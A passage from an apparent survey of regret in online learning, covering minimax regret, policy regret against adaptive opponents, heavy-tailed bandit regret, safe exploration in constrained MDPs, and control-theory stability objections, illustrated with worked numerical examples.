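Later work connects minimax regret with maximising expected payoff. *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (Hayashi, 2008) gives axioms for an agent that considers a set of possible probability distributions and minimises the largest expected regret over that set. If the set contains every distribution, this is Savage's minimax regret rule. If it contains only one, the agent maximises expected payoff, because expected regret is then a constant minus expected payoff. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses the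 effect of irrelevant options on an agent's choices to define how much ambiguity the agent perceives. By this definition, an agent whose choices never depend on irrelevant options perceives no ambiguity.

Suppose the agent in the example knows that the probability of state 1 is between 45% and 55%. With only $a$ and $b$ on the menu, the largest expected regret is 2.2 for $a$ and 3.3 for $b$. Adding $c$ raises these to 4.95 and 5.55, so $a$ still ranks above $b$. This substantially answers Chernoff's objection, since it ties the menu effect to a lack of knowledge about probabilities, but it doesn't help an agent who has no such knowledge.

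A planner who uses minimax regret can also end up with a decision rule they no longer want to follow after seeing the data. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) apply minimax regret to an experiment in which researchers told some Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 informed men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 1 of the 16 uninformed men. A planner who wants more sign-ups would presumably provide the information. But the planner must choose the minimax-regret rule before seeing any data, and that rule scores each group by its successes minus half its size. The informed men score −8 and the uninformed men −7, so a planner who follows the rule withholds the information. Lim and Park give axioms for an alternative under which the planner can, for example, minimise the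 largest regret over a confidence interval calculated from the data. A planner who does this provides the information in this subgroup.

### Does the menu matter to a learner?

In online learning, the theorist fixes the comparator class before the run. On any given sequence of losses, each learner's regret is its total loss minus the same benchmark, so ranking learners by regret gives the same order as ranking them by total loss. A larger class raises every learner's regret by the same amount. This also applies to Bayesian regret, because the prior is fixed.

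The menu effect also occurs when a theorist ranks learners by worst-case regret. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are now two learning algorithms, and the table gives their total rewards in two environments. If the best comparator earns 6 in the first environment and 4 in the second, $a$ has the lower worst-case regret. If the theorist adds a comparator that earns −2 and 9, $b$ has the lower worst-case regret, though neither algorithm's behaviour has changed. Chernoff's objection therefore also applies to the choice of comparator class, which is up to the theorist.

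The objection is much weaker against a regret bound used as a guarantee. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) defends minimax regret because a rule with small maximum regret is close to optimal in every state. A bound on a learner's worst-case regret has the same meaning, whether or not anyone thinks minimising the worst case is rational. A few extra comparators also change such guarantees little. Adding an eleventh action to a problem with ten raises Hedge's bound over 10,000 rounds from about 107 to about 109. Letting the comparator switch actions freely would change the guarantee far more.

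### Defecting against tit-for-tat

The objection about reactive environments is more serious for learning theory. The prisoner's dilemma shows why. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

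Against tit-for-tat in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, a learner that always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. To calculate its external regret, we hold tit-for-tat's moves fixed at one cooperation followed by 99 defections. Always cooperating would have earned only 3 points against those moves, so always defecting was the best fixed action and the learner's regret is zero. But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the learner would have earned 300.

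| The learner's play | Actual total | Best fixed action, opponent's moves held fixed | External regret | Best fixed action, opponent reacting | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

External regret ranks these two learners in the wrong order, and the problem extends beyond these two strategies. With the opponent's moves held fixed, defecting instead of cooperating always gains at least 1, so a learner that cooperates in $k$ rounds has an external regret of at least $k$. A learner with sublinear regret must therefore defect in almost every round of a long run. Against tit-for-tat, its average reward then falls to 1, although it could have been 3.

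One reply to the objection is that the environment does not react to the learner. This is often a reasonable assumption, for example when a small investor's trades hardly move prices. External regret is also the right measure for computing equilibria in zero-sum games, but it is hard to defend outside such cases. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that external regret has no natural interpretation when the adversary adapts to the learner.

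### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret as a replacement. They let the loss in round $t$ depend on all of the learner's actions so far, and write it as $f_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)$. External regret compares the learner's expected total loss with

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, u)\right]$$

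for the best fixed action $u$. This is the total for a player who somehow plays $u$ in secret while the adversary reacts to somebody else's moves. Policy regret replaces the learner's history with the comparator's own:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1, \ldots, a_t)\right] - \min_u \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u, \ldots, u)$$

If the adversary ignores the learner's past actions, the two measures are the same. If the adversary reacts to them, a learner can lower its external regret without choosing better actions. Arora and colleagues imagine a learner that finds an action after which the adversary always gives every action a loss of 1 in the next round. If the learner keeps repeating that action, its regret stays constant, but only because it is "learning how to make its competitors look bad".

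Policy regret has a serious drawback, which is that no learner can keep it sublinear against every adversary. The proof is short. Pick any action that the learner might take in the first round, and call its probability $p$. The adversary sets the first loss to 0. If the learner took that action, every later loss is 1, and otherwise every later loss is 0. The learner's expected total loss is $p(T-1)$, while a comparator that always plays a different action loses nothing. With ten equally likely first actions and 10,000 rounds, the policy regret is about 1,000. The external regret is zero, because after the first round all actions have the same loss. (This adversary is in effect a trap, entered by chance on the first move.)

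The way out is to assume that the adversary has a bounded memory, so that losses depend only on the learner's current action and its last $m$. Arora and colleagues then take any bandit algorithm with low external regret and slow it down:

1. Divide the run into blocks of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau$ is larger than $m$.
2. At the start of each block, ask the algorithm for an action and play it throughout the block.
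3. At the end of the block, report the average loss to the algorithm as if the block had been a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current action, so the losses are the ones that a player who always took that action would incur. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R\Big(\frac{T}{\tau}\Big) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

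The middle term covers the first $m$ rounds of each block, when the adversary may still be reacting to earlier actions. Longer blocks reduce this term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, the best compromise is a block length of order $T^{1/3}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

Tit-for-tat has a memory of one round. Over a million rounds, the blocks would be about 47 rounds long. With the payoffs rescaled, the bound guarantees an expected average reward of at least about 2.79 per round, whereas a learner with low external regret would get about 1.

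### Opponents who remember

A fixed action is a weak comparator in a repeated game, where good strategies often respond to what the other player does. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, therefore define repeated policy regret. If $J_T(\pi, \sigma)$ is the learner's expected total loss when it uses the strategies $\pi$ and its opponents use $\sigma$, the definition is

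$$J_T(\pi, \sigma) - \min_{\hat\pi \in \mathcal{C}} J_T(\hat\pi, \sigma)$$

Each strategy in the comparator class $\mathcal{C}$ can depend on the history of play and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have sublinear regret by this measure. In a game of 100 rounds, each earns 300. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302.

Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee sublinear repeated policy regret unless the comparator's strategy changes slowly enough and neither the comparator nor the opponents have perfect recall. Limiting the number of rounds an opponent remembers is not enough. For example, an opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round remembers only one round, but a single defection by the learner makes it defect forever, because each of its defections triggers the next.

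To exclude such cases, the paper requires the influence of the past to fade. If two histories agree on the last $L$ rounds, the probabilities that a player gives to any action after them may differ by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma^{L+1}}$$

for some constant $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and five rounds in common, the probabilities differ by less than 2%. Exact tit-for-tat fails this test for every $\gamma$, since a single move by the learner can change its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. A player who copies the learner's last move 90% of the time passes with $\gamma = 0.9$.

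The guarantees for efficient algorithms need further assumptions. One algorithm, which uses gradient descent to minimise a simplified version of the regret, requires $\gamma$ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. No history can then change the probability of an action by more than a factor of 8/7, which leaves little room for reward and punishment. Another algorithm works against opponents with bounded memory who change their strategies slowly and make some random moves, such as a tit-for-tat player who makes occasional mistakes. In experiments with games such as Stag Hunt, where cooperation is best for both players but risky for each, minimising the new measures led to more cooperation and higher payoffs.

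### Predictions that change the outcome

The environment can react to a move in a game, and it can also react to a forecast, which researchers call performative prediction. Koolen's shirt maker is an example, because its products changed what customers wanted.

Suppose a bank forecasts what share of a group of borrowers will default. It charges more interest when the forecast is higher, and the higher payments cause more defaults. If the forecast is $\theta$, the actual default rate is $0.2 + 0.5\,\theta$. If the bank always forecasts 40%, then 40% of borrowers default. If we hold the borrowers' behaviour fixed, no other constant forecast has a lower expected squared error, so the bank has no regret. Its expected error is 0.24 per borrower. If the bank had always forecast 0%, only 20% would have defaulted, and the error would have been 0.20. Its policy regret is therefore 0.04 per borrower.

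However, the forecast with the lower error is wrong by 20 percentage points, while the other is exactly right. The wrong forecast scores better only because people who seldom default are easier to predict. A forecaster trained to have low policy regret has an incentive to push people towards predictable behaviour. That helps the borrowers here, but nothing in the measure ensures that it will. External regret does not reward this kind of influence, which may be a reason to prefer it when the designer wants only accurate forecasts.

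### Newcomb's problem

In some problems the environment reacts to a prediction of what the learner will do. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes as a conflict between dominance and expected utility. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both gives the agent $1,000 more, but agents who take only the opaque box usually end up much richer. *Embedded Agency* (2019) counts the prisoner's dilemma between identical twins as the same kind of problem, since each player's choice is evidence of what the other will do.

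Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied reinforcement learning in such environments in 2021. Their learners estimate each action's value from past rewards and favour the actions with the highest estimates. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In some environments, no optimal policy meets this condition. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) generalises their setting and notes that in the formal version of Newcomb's problem, the optimal strategy is clearly to take one box.

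Suppose the predictor knows the learner's probability $p$ of taking one box, but not the outcome of its random draw, and fills the opaque box with probability $p$. Taking one box then earns $1,000,000\,p$ dollars on average, and taking both earns $1,000 more. A learner that compares the two payoffs will move towards taking both boxes, which reduces $p$ until the learner earns only $1,000 per round. It then has no external regret, but always taking one box would have earned $999,000 more per round.

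If the predictor instead predicts each actual choice with 99% accuracy, the learner averages $990,000 when it takes one box and $11,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take one. By external regret, it is now making a $1,000 mistake in every round.

Whether taking only one box in Newcomb's problem is really a mistake depends on a long-standing dispute. Causal decision theorists hold that an agent should consider only what its action causes. They would take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, and external regret also compares actions with the contents held fixed. Evidential decision theorists also consider what an action indicates about the prediction, so they would take only one. The objection from tit-for-tat doesn't depend on this dispute, because defecting causes the opponent to defect in the next round, and both theories count that loss against defecting.

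## Averages, rare losses and safety constraints

Most of the bandit bounds so far limit expected regret, which is an average over all the runs that chance could produce. Over a million rounds, a learner with a regret of 100 in every run has the same expected regret as one with no regret in 99.9% of runs and a regret of 100,000 in the rest. The difference between them matters to anyone who can run the learner only once.

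Totals within a single run can hide just as much. If a learner has to keep some cost under a limit, a very careful episode can offset a dangerous one in the total. Safe reinforcement learning studies learners that must respect such limits while they learn. Researchers in the field have responded by changing what they add up or by requiring the limit to hold at every step.

### Rare runs with very large regret

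Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, studied algorithms tuned to the Lai–Robbins bound, whose expected regret grows as slowly as possible. For Gaussian rewards and many other continuous distributions, they proved that the regret $R(T)$ of such an algorithm satisfies

$$\Pr[R(T) > x] \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for $x$ between any small power of $T$ and a fixed fraction of $T$, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power. A regret above 100,000 is then only about ten times rarer than one above 10,000. The tail could hardly be heavier, because the chance of a regret above $x$ can't exceed the expected regret divided by $x$.

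The usual cause is bad luck with the best machine. Suppose two machines pay Gaussian rewards with variance 1 and averages $\mu_1 > \mu_2$, and the better one pays so badly at first that its observed average is some $z$ below $\mu_2$. A tuned algorithm plays a machine that looks this bad only about $n = 2\ln T/(\mu_2 - z)^2$ times in $T$ rounds. The chance that $n$ rewards from the better machine average about $z$ is roughly

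$$e^{-n(\mu_1 - z)^2/2} = T^{-\left(\frac{\mu_1 - z}{\mu_2 - z}\right)^2}$$

The exponent approaches −1 as $z$ falls, so the learner has a probability of about $1/T$ of playing the wrong machine for nearly the whole run. Overrating the worse machine is a much smaller danger, because that machine would have to pay unusually well in a number of rounds proportional to $T$, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows.

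Rewards of 0 or 1 give a somewhat lighter tail. For machines with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, Fan and Glynn's formula for KL-UCB, a tuned relative of UCB1, gives a tail probability of about $x^{-1.32}$. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) proves the first upper bound on the tail for optimal algorithms that don't assume a parametric family of rewards.

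Tuned algorithms are also sensitive to errors in the model. For KL-UCB designed for independent Gaussian rewards, Fan and Glynn's results imply that expected regret is no longer logarithmic in cases like these:

| Error in the model | Expected regret grows at least about as fast as |
|---|---|
| True variance 10% above the assumed variance | $T^{0.09}$ |
| True variance twice the assumed variance | $T^{0.5}$ |
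| Correct variance, but a correlation of 0.5 between a machine's successive rewards | $T^{0.67}$ |

The 10% error matters little at ordinary horizons, since $T^{0.09}$ doesn't overtake $\ln T$ until $T$ is close to $10^{18}$, but the other two do matter there.

### Paying for a lighter tail

Fan and Glynn propose exploring more. If the learner explores $1+b$ times as much, the tail of the regret distribution falls at least as fast as $x^{-(1+b)}$, but expected regret rises by a factor of $1+b$. For Gaussian rewards, the extra exploration also keeps regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most $1+b$ times the assumed one.

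Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, went further by changing the bonus that a UCB learner adds to a machine's average after $n$ plays. With noise level $\sigma$ and a tuning constant $\eta$, they replaced

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta \ln T}{n}} \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{\sigma\sqrt{\eta\, T \ln T}}{n}$$

The new bonus is $\sqrt{T/n}$ times the usual one. Over 10,000 rounds, that makes it ten times as large for a machine with 100 plays and twice as large for one with 2,500, so a few unlucky rewards are no longer enough to make the learner neglect a machine. The probability of linear regret falls to $e^{-\Omega(\sqrt{T})}$, with an exponent whose magnitude grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, while the worst-case expected regret is still of order $\sqrt{T \ln T}$.

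In exchange, the learner has higher regret on easy problems. It tries both machines for about $\sqrt{T}$ rounds even if one is obviously better, so its regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\ln T$. At a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $\ln T$ is about 14. Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that some increase is unavoidable, because a learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every fixed problem cannot have such a light tail.

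The simulations used two machines that paid 0.2 and 0.8 on average, over 500 rounds. With little exploration, ordinary UCB ended a sizeable share of runs with a total near 100, about what the worse machine pays over 500 rounds. The modified version had almost no such runs. Across the settings tested, the best average total was 390 for ordinary UCB and 393 for the modified version, out of a possible 400, so the protection did not lower the best average total here.

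Other researchers study risk-averse bandits, ranking machines by criteria that account for risk as well as average reward. One criterion subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Another, conditional value-at-risk, uses the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. By that measure, a machine that always pays 0.5 beats one that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, even though the second has a higher average. These criteria change the comparator, but they alone don't limit how often bad luck leads a learner to settle on the wrong machine.

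### Violations that cancel

To state a safety limit formally, most researchers use a constrained MDP, which has a cost as well as a reward for each action. If $V_r(\pi)$ and $V_c(\pi)$ are the expected total reward and cost of policy $\pi$ in one episode, the goal is

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the limit. The learner knows the limit but has to discover the rewards, costs and transition probabilities.

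Suppose a delivery robot chooses once per episode whether to drive fast or slowly. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 0.2, driving slowly has zero reward and zero cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1 per episode. The best permitted policy is to toss a fair coin, which has an expected reward of 0.5 and an expected cost of 0.1. A robot that instead drives fast in 50 episodes and slowly in 50 exceeds the limit by 0.1 in each fast episode and stays 0.1 below it in each slow one, so its net violation is zero. Its regret is also zero, because each fast episode earns 0.5 more than the best permitted policy and each slow one earns 0.5 less.

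Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguished this net sum from one in which only the excesses count. Over $K$ episodes with policies $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_K$, the two measures are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(V_c(\pi_k) - \tau\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\{0,\, V_c(\pi_k) - \tau\}$$

The alternating robot has a net sum of 0, but its sum of excesses is $50 \times 0.1 = 5$. Bounding the sum of excesses also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total is 5, at most 50 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. Efroni and colleagues make the same change to the regret for reward, so that high rewards earned by breaking the limit can't offset low ones.

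Efroni and colleagues proved bounds of order $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes for methods that solve a linear program in every episode. In these bounds, good episodes cannot offset bad ones. The methods are slow on large problems, so practitioners usually prefer primal–dual methods, which maximise reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times cost. The weight rises after a violation and falls when the cost is below its limit. For primal–dual methods, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the net sums, which allow this offsetting.

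For example, the robot does best to drive fast when the penalty is below 5 and slowly when it is above 5. If the penalty hovers around 5, the robot switches back and forth. Its average behaviour approaches the coin toss, but its individual policies need not do so.

In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) damped these oscillations by adding a small reward for randomness and a term that restrains the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on constraint violations. They proved the first bound for an efficient primal–dual method in which good episodes don't cancel bad ones. The bound is of order $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes, which at a million episodes, ignoring constants, still allows an average excess of 0.38 per episode. In simulations on a small random problem, the older methods kept violating the limit while the damped version settled down, yet the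 older methods looked better by the net measure, which allows cancellation.

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reduced the order to $\sqrt{K}$. Their price has only two values, zero when the estimated cost is within the limit and a high value when it is not. In the robot's case the high price is 20. Driving fast with probability $p$ then has a score of

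$$p - 20\max\{0,\; 0.2p - 0.1\}$$

which is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the robot has a reason to choose the coin toss itself. To set the high price, the learner must know the safety margin, which is how far below the limit the cost of the safest policy lies.

Even the sum of excesses still involves some averaging, because the limit applies to a policy's expected cost and not to what happens in an episode. A robot that tosses the coin in every episode has no violation by this measure, yet it drives fast in about 50 of 100 episodes, as the alternating robot does.

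### What a safe learner must know in advance

Müller and colleagues point out that exploring an unknown constrained MDP without violations requires further assumptions, because a learner otherwise can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. The papers that guarantee few or no violations differ mainly in what they assume.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give the learner a policy that is strictly safe, meaning that its cost is below the limit. In each episode, the learner does the following:

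1. It estimates the rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past episodes.
2. It adds an allowance for error to every reward and every cost, which makes it optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs.
3. If the known policy's pessimistic cost is still at or above the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, the learner plays that policy again.
4. Otherwise it plays the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit.

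With high probability, every episode's policy stays within the cost limit, and the regret for reward is of order $\sqrt{K}$. The learner can't be optimistic about costs as it is about rewards, because it would discover that it had underestimated a cost only by incurring it.

The safety margin, the gap between the known policy's expected cost and the limit, determines how much the learner can explore. Suppose the known policy costs 0.02, the limit is 0.1, and an untried action might cost as much as 1. The learner can take that action with a probability of about 8% and keep its expected cost within the limit. If the known policy costs 0.06 instead, the probability falls to about 4%, so learning takes longer. The main term of the regret bound is therefore inversely proportional to the margin. A learner with "zero violation" can still exceed the limit in a single episode, because the constraint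 applies to expected cost. If the untried action does cost 1, the learner may incur ten times the limit in about one episode in twelve until it learns to avoid that action.

Liu and colleagues also study a learner that knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. Its total violation stays below a constant however long the run, but this is a net total, so episodes below the safety limit can offset violations in others. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) gives a constant bound without this offsetting when the learner knows only that a strictly safe policy exists. Its algorithm finds such a policy in a constant number of episodes.

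*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) achieves nearly constant violation with a primal–dual method. In episode $t$, the learner aims below the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly as $t^{-1/6}$, so after a million episodes the margin is about a tenth of its starting size. This margin raises the regret for reward to order $K^{5/6}$ over $K$ episodes. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{K}$.

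The table compares these guarantees by their order of growth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Regret for reward | Violation | Can violations cancel? | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | No | That a safe policy exists |
| Müller and colleagues | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | No | A safety margin, to set its parameters |
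| Stradi and colleagues | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | No | The safety margin |
| Liu and colleagues, safe policy known | $\sqrt{K}$ | Zero | No | A strictly safe policy |
| Liu and colleagues, only its cost known | $\sqrt{K}$ | Constant | Yes | The cost of a strictly safe policy |
| *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* | Sublinear | Constant | No | That a strictly safe policy exists |
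| *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* | $K^{5/6}$ | Nearly constant | No | A safety margin, to set its parameters |

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) still uses net violation. Work on hard limits also continues, for example in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026).

### Floors under performance and safety

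A company that already has a working strategy may want to try others without losing much revenue on the way. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, require the learner to keep its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times, and not only by the end of the run. If $r(a)$ is the average reward of action $a$ and $b$ is the baseline action, *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the condition as

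$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r(a_i) \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, r(b) \quad \text{for every } t$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the baseline that the company is willing to risk.

The learner meets the condition by building up a surplus before it explores. If the baseline gives a reward of 0.5 per round and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the running average must stay at 0.45 or above, so each round of the baseline adds 0.05 to the surplus. An untried action might give no reward, which would use up 0.45. The learner can therefore first try one in round 10, after nine rounds of the baseline. If the action does well, the surplus grows faster and the learner can explore more. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) argues that a company can often estimate the baseline's rewards well from its own past data.

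A budget also lets the learner offset later losses with earlier savings. After 1,000 rounds of the baseline, the learner has saved 50, enough for 111 rounds in a row with no reward. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) rules this out by requiring every action's expected reward to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. In that paper, rewards are a linear function of an action's features, so a learner can learn something at little risk by making a small change to the baseline action.

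The budget is harder to manage in an MDP because an experiment can leave the learner in a bad state, and going back to the baseline policy may not immediately restore the baseline's rewards. Efroni and colleagues add that conservative methods have strong guarantees but perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, keeps safety rather than revenue above a floor. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses it to tune the controller of a small flying robot, where a bad setting could cause a crash. Every setting that the learner tries must perform above some threshold $h$. The learner starts with at least one setting known to be safe and models performance with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and a range of uncertainty for every setting. In the original version it also knows a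 Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how fast performance can change from one setting to the next. It then repeats these steps:

1. Mark a setting $x'$ as safe if some safe setting $x$ performs well enough that $\text{lower}(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$, where $\text{lower}(x)$ is the bottom of the range for $x$.
2. Among the safe settings, find those that could be the best and those that could enlarge the safe set.
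3. Test whichever of these has the most uncertain performance, and update the model.

With $h = 0.5$ and $L = 2$, if a setting performs at 0.8 or better, every setting within 0.15 of it is safe. But if performance can change twice as fast as $L$ assumes, a setting 0.15 away might perform at only 0.2. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular variants calculate the safe set without a Lipschitz constant. These variants depend on the Gaussian process alone. SafeOpt can't cross a wide unsafe region to reach better settings on the other side, so its natural comparator is the best setting it can reach safely.

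### Writing the cost into the objective

A defender of regret can reply that these complaints are about the objective. If the designer subtracts from the reward a penalty for each unwanted effect, a learner with low regret on the resulting objective will balance reward against those effects correctly. This is a good reply when the designer would accept more of an unwanted effect for more reward at a known rate. For example, a delivery firm that counts each unit of wear on its robot as a $5 cost needs no separate limit on wear.

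If the designer wants to enforce a limit, the right penalty depends on rewards and harms that the learner has yet to discover. Even the right penalty may not enforce the limit. At a penalty of exactly 5, the delivery robot does equally well by always driving fast, always driving slowly or mixing the two in any proportion, so it can ignore the limit and still have zero regret. A penalty that applies only above the limit fixes this, but the designer then needs to know roughly how large the safety margin is.

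Counting harm as part of the loss doesn't deal with heavy tails either, because the expected total can be low even if a few runs go terribly. A designer who dislikes large regret could aim for low expected squared regret instead, but that isn't a sum of losses from separate rounds, and the usual algorithms don't control it. Fan and Glynn show that for a tuned algorithm with continuous rewards, expected squared regret grows roughly in proportion to $T$, not as $(\ln T)^2$.

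Assigning a larger loss to disasters does little to reduce the number of them that a regret bound allows. Suppose a disaster counts as a loss of a million and ordinary losses stay between 0 and 1. Hedge's bound scales with the largest possible loss, so with 10 actions and 10,000 rounds it rises from 107 to about 107 million, equivalent to 107 disasters. If a disaster counts as a loss of a billion, the bound still allows 107 disasters. If the designer knows beforehand that one of the actions never causes a disaster, Freund and Schapire's bound for a good comparator reduces this number to about 2.5, but assigning disasters an even larger loss can't bring it close to zero. Liu and colleagues still use regret to measure reward, but their learner avoids violations because it starts with a policy known to be safe.

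## Objections from control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, such as aircraft, by repeated small corrections. Control engineers require a controller that learns while it operates to keep every signal within bounds and to shrink the error to zero, or at least to a small range, even if their model of the system is somewhat wrong. A regret bound guarantees none of this directly, because it only limits the controller's total loss relative to a comparator's.

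### Stability, robustness and worst-case gain

Let $x_t$ be how far an aircraft's nose is from level at step $t$, $u_t$ the correction from the controller, and $w_t$ the effect of a gust of wind. Suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

With no correction, the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. Under linear feedback, the controller applies $u_t = -K x_t$ for some gain $K$, so the factor becomes $1.2 - K$. With $K = 0.7$, the deviation halves at every step if there are no gusts. Such a system is asymptotically stable, meaning any initial deviation dies out. In *Introduction to Online Control*, Hazan and Singh (2022) compare a stable equilibrium to a ball at the bottom of a pit and an unstable one to a ball on top of a mountain.

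Their textbook also has a definition that allows for gusts. A controller is $\gamma$-stabilizing if the deviation always stays at or below $\gamma$, for every initial deviation and every sequence of gusts no larger than 1. For $K = 0.7$, $\gamma$ is 2, because the controller halves a deviation of 2 to 1 and a gust can then add at most 1.

A controller is robust if it tolerates errors in the model. If the aircraft's elevators are $b$ times as effective as the model assumes, the factor is $1.2 - Kb$. With a gain of $K = 0.7$, the system is stable for any $b$ between about 0.3 and 3.1. With $K = 2.1$, the factor is −0.9 if the model is exact, so the system is also stable, but the deviation would grow if the elevators were just 5% more effective than expected.

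Engineers can also limit the damage from the worst possible gusts. Goel and Hassibi (2021), in *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control*, describe $H_\infty$ ("H-infinity") control as minimising the worst-case gain from disturbances to cost. In the aircraft example, with squared deviations and squared corrections as costs, this gain is

$$\sup_{w} \frac{\sum_t (x_t^2 + u_t^2)}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

For $K = 0.7$, the total cost is at most about 6 times the sum of the squared gusts, for any sequence of gusts.

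### Fifty idle steps

Suppose a learner applies no correction for the first 50 steps and a perfect one from then on. Without gusts, an initial deviation of 1 grows to $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. If the loss at each step is the size of the deviation, the learner's total loss is about 54,600, while a controller that corrected at once would have had a total loss of 1.

The learner's regret stays at about 54,600 however long the run continues, which averages about 0.00005 per step over a billion steps. The learner therefore easily meets the standard of sublinear regret, but a real aircraft would be lost within the first 50 steps.

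The calculation also assumes that the controller can apply a correction of any size, and cancelling a deviation of 9,100 takes a correction of about 10,900. If the largest possible correction is 1, nothing can reduce a deviation above 5, because a deviation that large grows by more than 1 per step. An idle learner's deviation passes 5 after nine steps, and the learner is then in a trap.

### Two styles of proof

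*Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) describes how researchers in control theory and machine learning came to seek different guarantees. Both fields began with gradient descent, which Whitaker used to tune a controller in real time and Widrow and Hoff used a year later to train a pattern classifier. Whitaker's original rule was not stable for systems with dynamics.

Early engineers tuned controllers by heuristics they called "adaptive", and in 1967 an experimental X-15 aircraft crashed with such a controller on board. Several decades of work on robust adaptive control followed. The crash is a warning about adapting without a proof of stability, but it is not evidence against regret bounds, since the engineers weren't using them.

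Gibson and Acharya compare a proof from each field. Both proofs concern gradient descent and track the squared distance from the learner's parameters to some good parameters. The regret proof is the one for Zinkevich's algorithm, except that the steps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. If the steps never shrank, the regret bound would grow linearly with $T$.

This proof assumes that the parameters and slopes are bounded. Gibson and Acharya consider that assumption reasonable for many prediction tasks but a "non starter" in control, where the learner's inputs are the states of the system, which depend on the learner's past actions. A bad parameter setting makes the next inputs larger, so nobody can bound them in advance.

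The stability proof concerns a learner that predicts $y_t = \theta^* \cdot x_t$, where $\theta^*$ is unknown. Its step size is $\alpha/(m + \|x_t\|^2)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 and $m$ positive. Let $e_t$ be the prediction error and $V_t = \|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2$. Then

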